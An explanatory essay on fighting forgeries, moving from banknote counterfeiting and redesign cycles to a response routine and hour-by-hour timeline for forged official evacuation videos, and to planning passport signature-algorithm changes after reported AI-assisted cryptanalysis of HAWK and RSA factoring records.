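Police in St. Thomas, Ontario, ask anyone who receives a suspect note to call them instead of passing it on, so that they can examine it and record how it turned up, CCentral reports. Shops, banks and the Bank's sorting machines also find fakes. All the fakes go to the RCMP's National Anti-Counterfeiting Bureau, where analysts compare each one with a national database. Fakes with the same flaws probably came from the same source, so a note from Halifax may help police identify a printer in Toronto.

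Responses to counterfeiting need to be fast because the people passing the fakes keep moving. New Brunswick's counterfeit taskforce required police districts to report every incident within 24 hours. It mapped the incidents and, if they formed a trend, warned the likely next targets. In 2006 the Bank and the RCMP also shortened the journey of fakes from bank branches to the laboratory, which gave the Bank more up-to-date figures and left police more time for investigations.

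Machine makers need the results too. In the euro area, a machine's test result is valid for a year, so manufacturers have to keep showing that their products can catch recent fakes. With its 2004 notes, the Bank of Canada for the first time showed new designs to the public weeks or months before issuing them, so that manufacturers could adjust their machines.

### Replacing a design before it fails

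Forgers get better at copying a note the longer it is in use. There was little counterfeiting of Canada's 1954 series for 13 years, but by 1973 there were more than 950 fakes for every million genuine $50 notes, and shops were reluctant to accept the note for years afterwards. The Bank of Canada used to bring out a new series about every 15 years, and after 2004 it planned to do so more often. A new series takes years to develop, so a central bank that waits for a crisis will start too late.

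Other currencies are also redesigned on long cycles. The European Central Bank issued its first notes in 2002 and its second series between 2013 and 2019. It began planning a third in 2021 and intended to choose the designs by the end of 2026 and issue the notes several years later. The published American timetable starts with a new $10 note in 2026 and reaches the $100 between 2034 and 2038. The current $100 dates from 2013, so it would be at least 21 years old when it is replaced.

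New notes also cost businesses money. The Bank of Canada spent nearly $20 million developing its polymer series, but banks, shops and makers of vending and gaming machines spent an estimated $100 million adapting their equipment. A polymer note costs 23 cents and a paper one 10 cents, but the polymer note lasts at least three and a half times as long, so it costs less per year of use.

A central bank must also decide whether old notes stay valid. The United States keeps every design valid. This reassures people who hold dollars at home, including many abroad who couldn't easily exchange them, but it lets a forger copy whichever design is easiest. The British Columbia group in Canada also copied an older design, using $100 notes from a 1975 series.

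Canada mostly removes old notes through the banks. Jamaica instead ended the legal tender status of its old cotton notes on 1 July 2025. Even so, 380 of the fakes found that year were copies of cotton notes, worth about three times as much as the polymer fakes, according to Jamaica Gleaner (2026). By December, polymer made up nearly 97% of the value of genuine notes. A country withdrawing notes therefore has to make sure shopkeepers know about it, as well as changing the law.

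### A response routine for official content

A communications office can copy much of the routine for suspect banknotes. It should provide an address and a phone number for reporting forgeries, with staff on duty at all hours if it issues emergency orders. Staff should number each report and save a copy of the forgery with the post's web address. They can then look for features that link it to earlier forgeries, such as the same account, script or payment details.

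The office should also promise to answer within a stated time, perhaps 30 minutes for anything that could put people in danger and one working day for the rest. It could publish how often it keeps this promise, as the Bank of Canada publishes its counterfeiting rate.

The office should respond to forgeries by keeping a public record of confirmed ones. Each entry should include a still picture with "forgery" written across it, an explanation of what is false, the time the forgery was confirmed, and a link to any genuine version, but no link to the forgery. The office should list only items that falsely claim to come from it, because it can check those against its own records.

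Publicity can also help a forger. If only 40 people have seen a fake notice, a press release may show it to thousands more. The office should therefore add it to the record quietly and save public warnings for forgeries that are spreading or dangerous.

Finally, the office needs named contacts at platforms and newsrooms before a forgery appears. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators can appoint "trusted flaggers", whose reports platforms must handle first.

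Platforms are also building tools to find fakes of particular people. In March 2026, YouTube opened its tool to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists (Axios, *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, 2026). TikTok followed on 20 November with a tool for politicians and accounts with many followers (CNA, *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally*, 2026). An official first proves their identity to an outside company, and TikTok then alerts them to suspicious videos or accounts, which they can report directly to its security staff (Kitson, *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*, 2026).

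These tools should shorten the time it takes to discover a forgery, but they search for a person's likeness, so they would probably miss a forged notice with a state seal, like the one in Mississippi, or an invented newsreader, like those in the Philippines. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* warns that detection doesn't guarantee removal, because the company protects parody and satire. Every official who might plausibly appear in an evacuation video should enrol, including the local fire chief.

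### A forged evacuation video, hour by hour

Suppose a forger posts a video in which a town's civil protection chief says the upstream dam is cracking and everyone must cross the bridge immediately. The chief's office has promised an answer within 30 minutes of the first report.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The forger posts the video |
| 14:20 | A resident calls the reporting line, and the duty officer saves a copy and the address of the post |
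| 14:25 | The officer finds no such order on the public list or in the signing log, then rings the chief and the dam operator on numbers already on file |
| 14:30 | A holding notice goes on the public page |
| 14:45 | Both confirm that there is no order and no fault at the dam, and a second official approves a signed denial |
| 14:50 | The denial goes to broadcasters, police, emergency call handlers, nearby towns and the platforms |
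| 15:00 to 16:00 | Local radio repeats the denial, police at the bridge turn drivers back, and staff search for copies and translations |
| 16:00 to 18:00 | The first platform removes the video, and staff press the others and send them the addresses of new copies |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | Reports tail off, and the day shift gives the night shift a list of copies still online |
| Next morning | The office adds the forgery to its public record and sends the evidence to the police |
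| Within a week | Staff review the times and fix the slowest step |

The holding notice could be worded to stay true whatever the officer learns next, for example: "At 14:30 there is no evacuation order on this page. We are checking a video that says there is. If you can see water rising, move to higher ground now."

The calls at 14:25 matter most because the signing log can show that the office didn't publish the video, but not that the dam is safe. A forger could exploit a real emergency, or the chief could have given an order on a doorstep without any paperwork. Denying a real danger would be far worse than taking another ten minutes, so if the dam operator doesn't answer, the office should say that it didn't issue the video and is still checking the dam.

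Speed still matters. If the video has 1,000 views at 14:30 and the number doubles every half hour, it has 2,000 by 15:00 and 32,000 by 17:00. An office that waited until 17:00 for the press team's afternoon meeting would have 16 times as many people to reach as one that responded at 15:00. No real video keeps doubling for long, but most of the avoidable harm comes early.

### Signature algorithms also wear out

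A digital signature is safe only while nobody can work out the secret key or forge a signature without it. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for signatures that quantum computers can't forge. Its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000, after HAWK had survived two years of expert review. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

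The attack effectively halves the key's strength, which cryptographers measure in bits. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so cutting the strength from 128 bits to 64 divides that work by 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so its designers lost only a proposal. A passport office that had been using it might have had to replace millions of booklets.

RSA, a much older method that many signatures still use, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. It is easy to find that 3,233 is 53 × 61, but the number in a typical RSA key has 2,048 bits, or 617 digits. Researchers test the method by factoring smaller numbers, and in 2020 the record reached 829 bits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that two larger challenge numbers, the 862-bit RSA-260 and then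 RSA-896, were factored 16 days apart in 2026.

These records don't put a 2,048-bit key in immediate danger. With the best general method published for ordinary computers, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. Factoring a 1,024-bit number, once a common key size, takes only about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit one. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA at any practical size, along with the elliptic-curve signatures that many passports use. But the records and the HAWK attack show that an issuer can't rely on an algorithm weakening slowly and predictably, so it needs a way to change algorithms before it knows which one will fail.

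### Planning the change for passports

Michele Mosca, a cryptographer, gives a simple test for when to start. An issuer is already late if

years a signature must hold + years needed to change > years until somebody can forge it

Suppose a country decides in January 2027 to change its passport algorithm, and updating its production line and other countries' border readers takes five years. It signs the last passport with the old algorithm at the end of 2031, and that passport expires at the end of 2041. The old algorithm must therefore stay secure for 15 years after the decision. Five years may be optimistic, since US border officers took 15 years to start checking signatures.

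A passport office can't easily sign a chip again once the holder has taken it home, so it could put two signatures on each new chip, one using an established algorithm and one using a newer type that should resist quantum computers. A forger would have to break both, so a quantum computer that broke the established signature would not be enough, and neither would a hidden weakness in the newer one, like HAWK's.

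Signing passports with both an old and a new algorithm works only if border readers require both signatures. If they accept either, a forger will attack the weaker one. Even readers that require both must accept older passports with a single signature, so a forger who broke the old algorithm could backdate a fake to 2028. Keeping every dollar design valid creates the same weakness. The issuing state can reduce the risk by keeping a list of hashes of the passports it signed with the old algorithm. Border officers elsewhere could then check whether a passport is on the list, and a backdated fake would not be.

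An evacuation order is easier to protect than a ministry's archive because its signature has to hold for only a few days. The ministry can add a new timestamp, using a stronger algorithm, to each old record before the original algorithm fails, so that viewers know the signature existed when it was still hard to forge. The steps for both passports and videos resemble replacing a banknote series.

| Banknotes | Signature algorithms |
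|---|---|
| Develop the next series while the current one is still safe | Test a second algorithm while the first is still sound |
| Show machine makers the new notes before issuing them | Give makers of checking software test files and certificates |
| Issue the new notes | Start signing with both algorithms |
| Have banks remove the old notes | Add new timestamps to archived records |
| End legal tender status on a published date | Tell checkers when to stop accepting the old algorithm alone |

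Invisible watermarks also need planned replacements. The foil patch on Canada's notes worked for about a decade before forgers could imitate it, and AI editing tools are changing faster than printing presses did. An office should record which version of a watermark each item carries and keep the old detector running after it introduces a new one. Otherwise it will lose the ability to check the watermarks in its own archive.

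An issuer can cheaply rehearse the switch to its reserve algorithm. Once a year, staff could sign a harmless notice with that algorithm, publish it and see which newsrooms, platforms and phones can verify it. Those that can't are like vending machines that reject a new banknote, and it is better to find them before the old algorithm fails.
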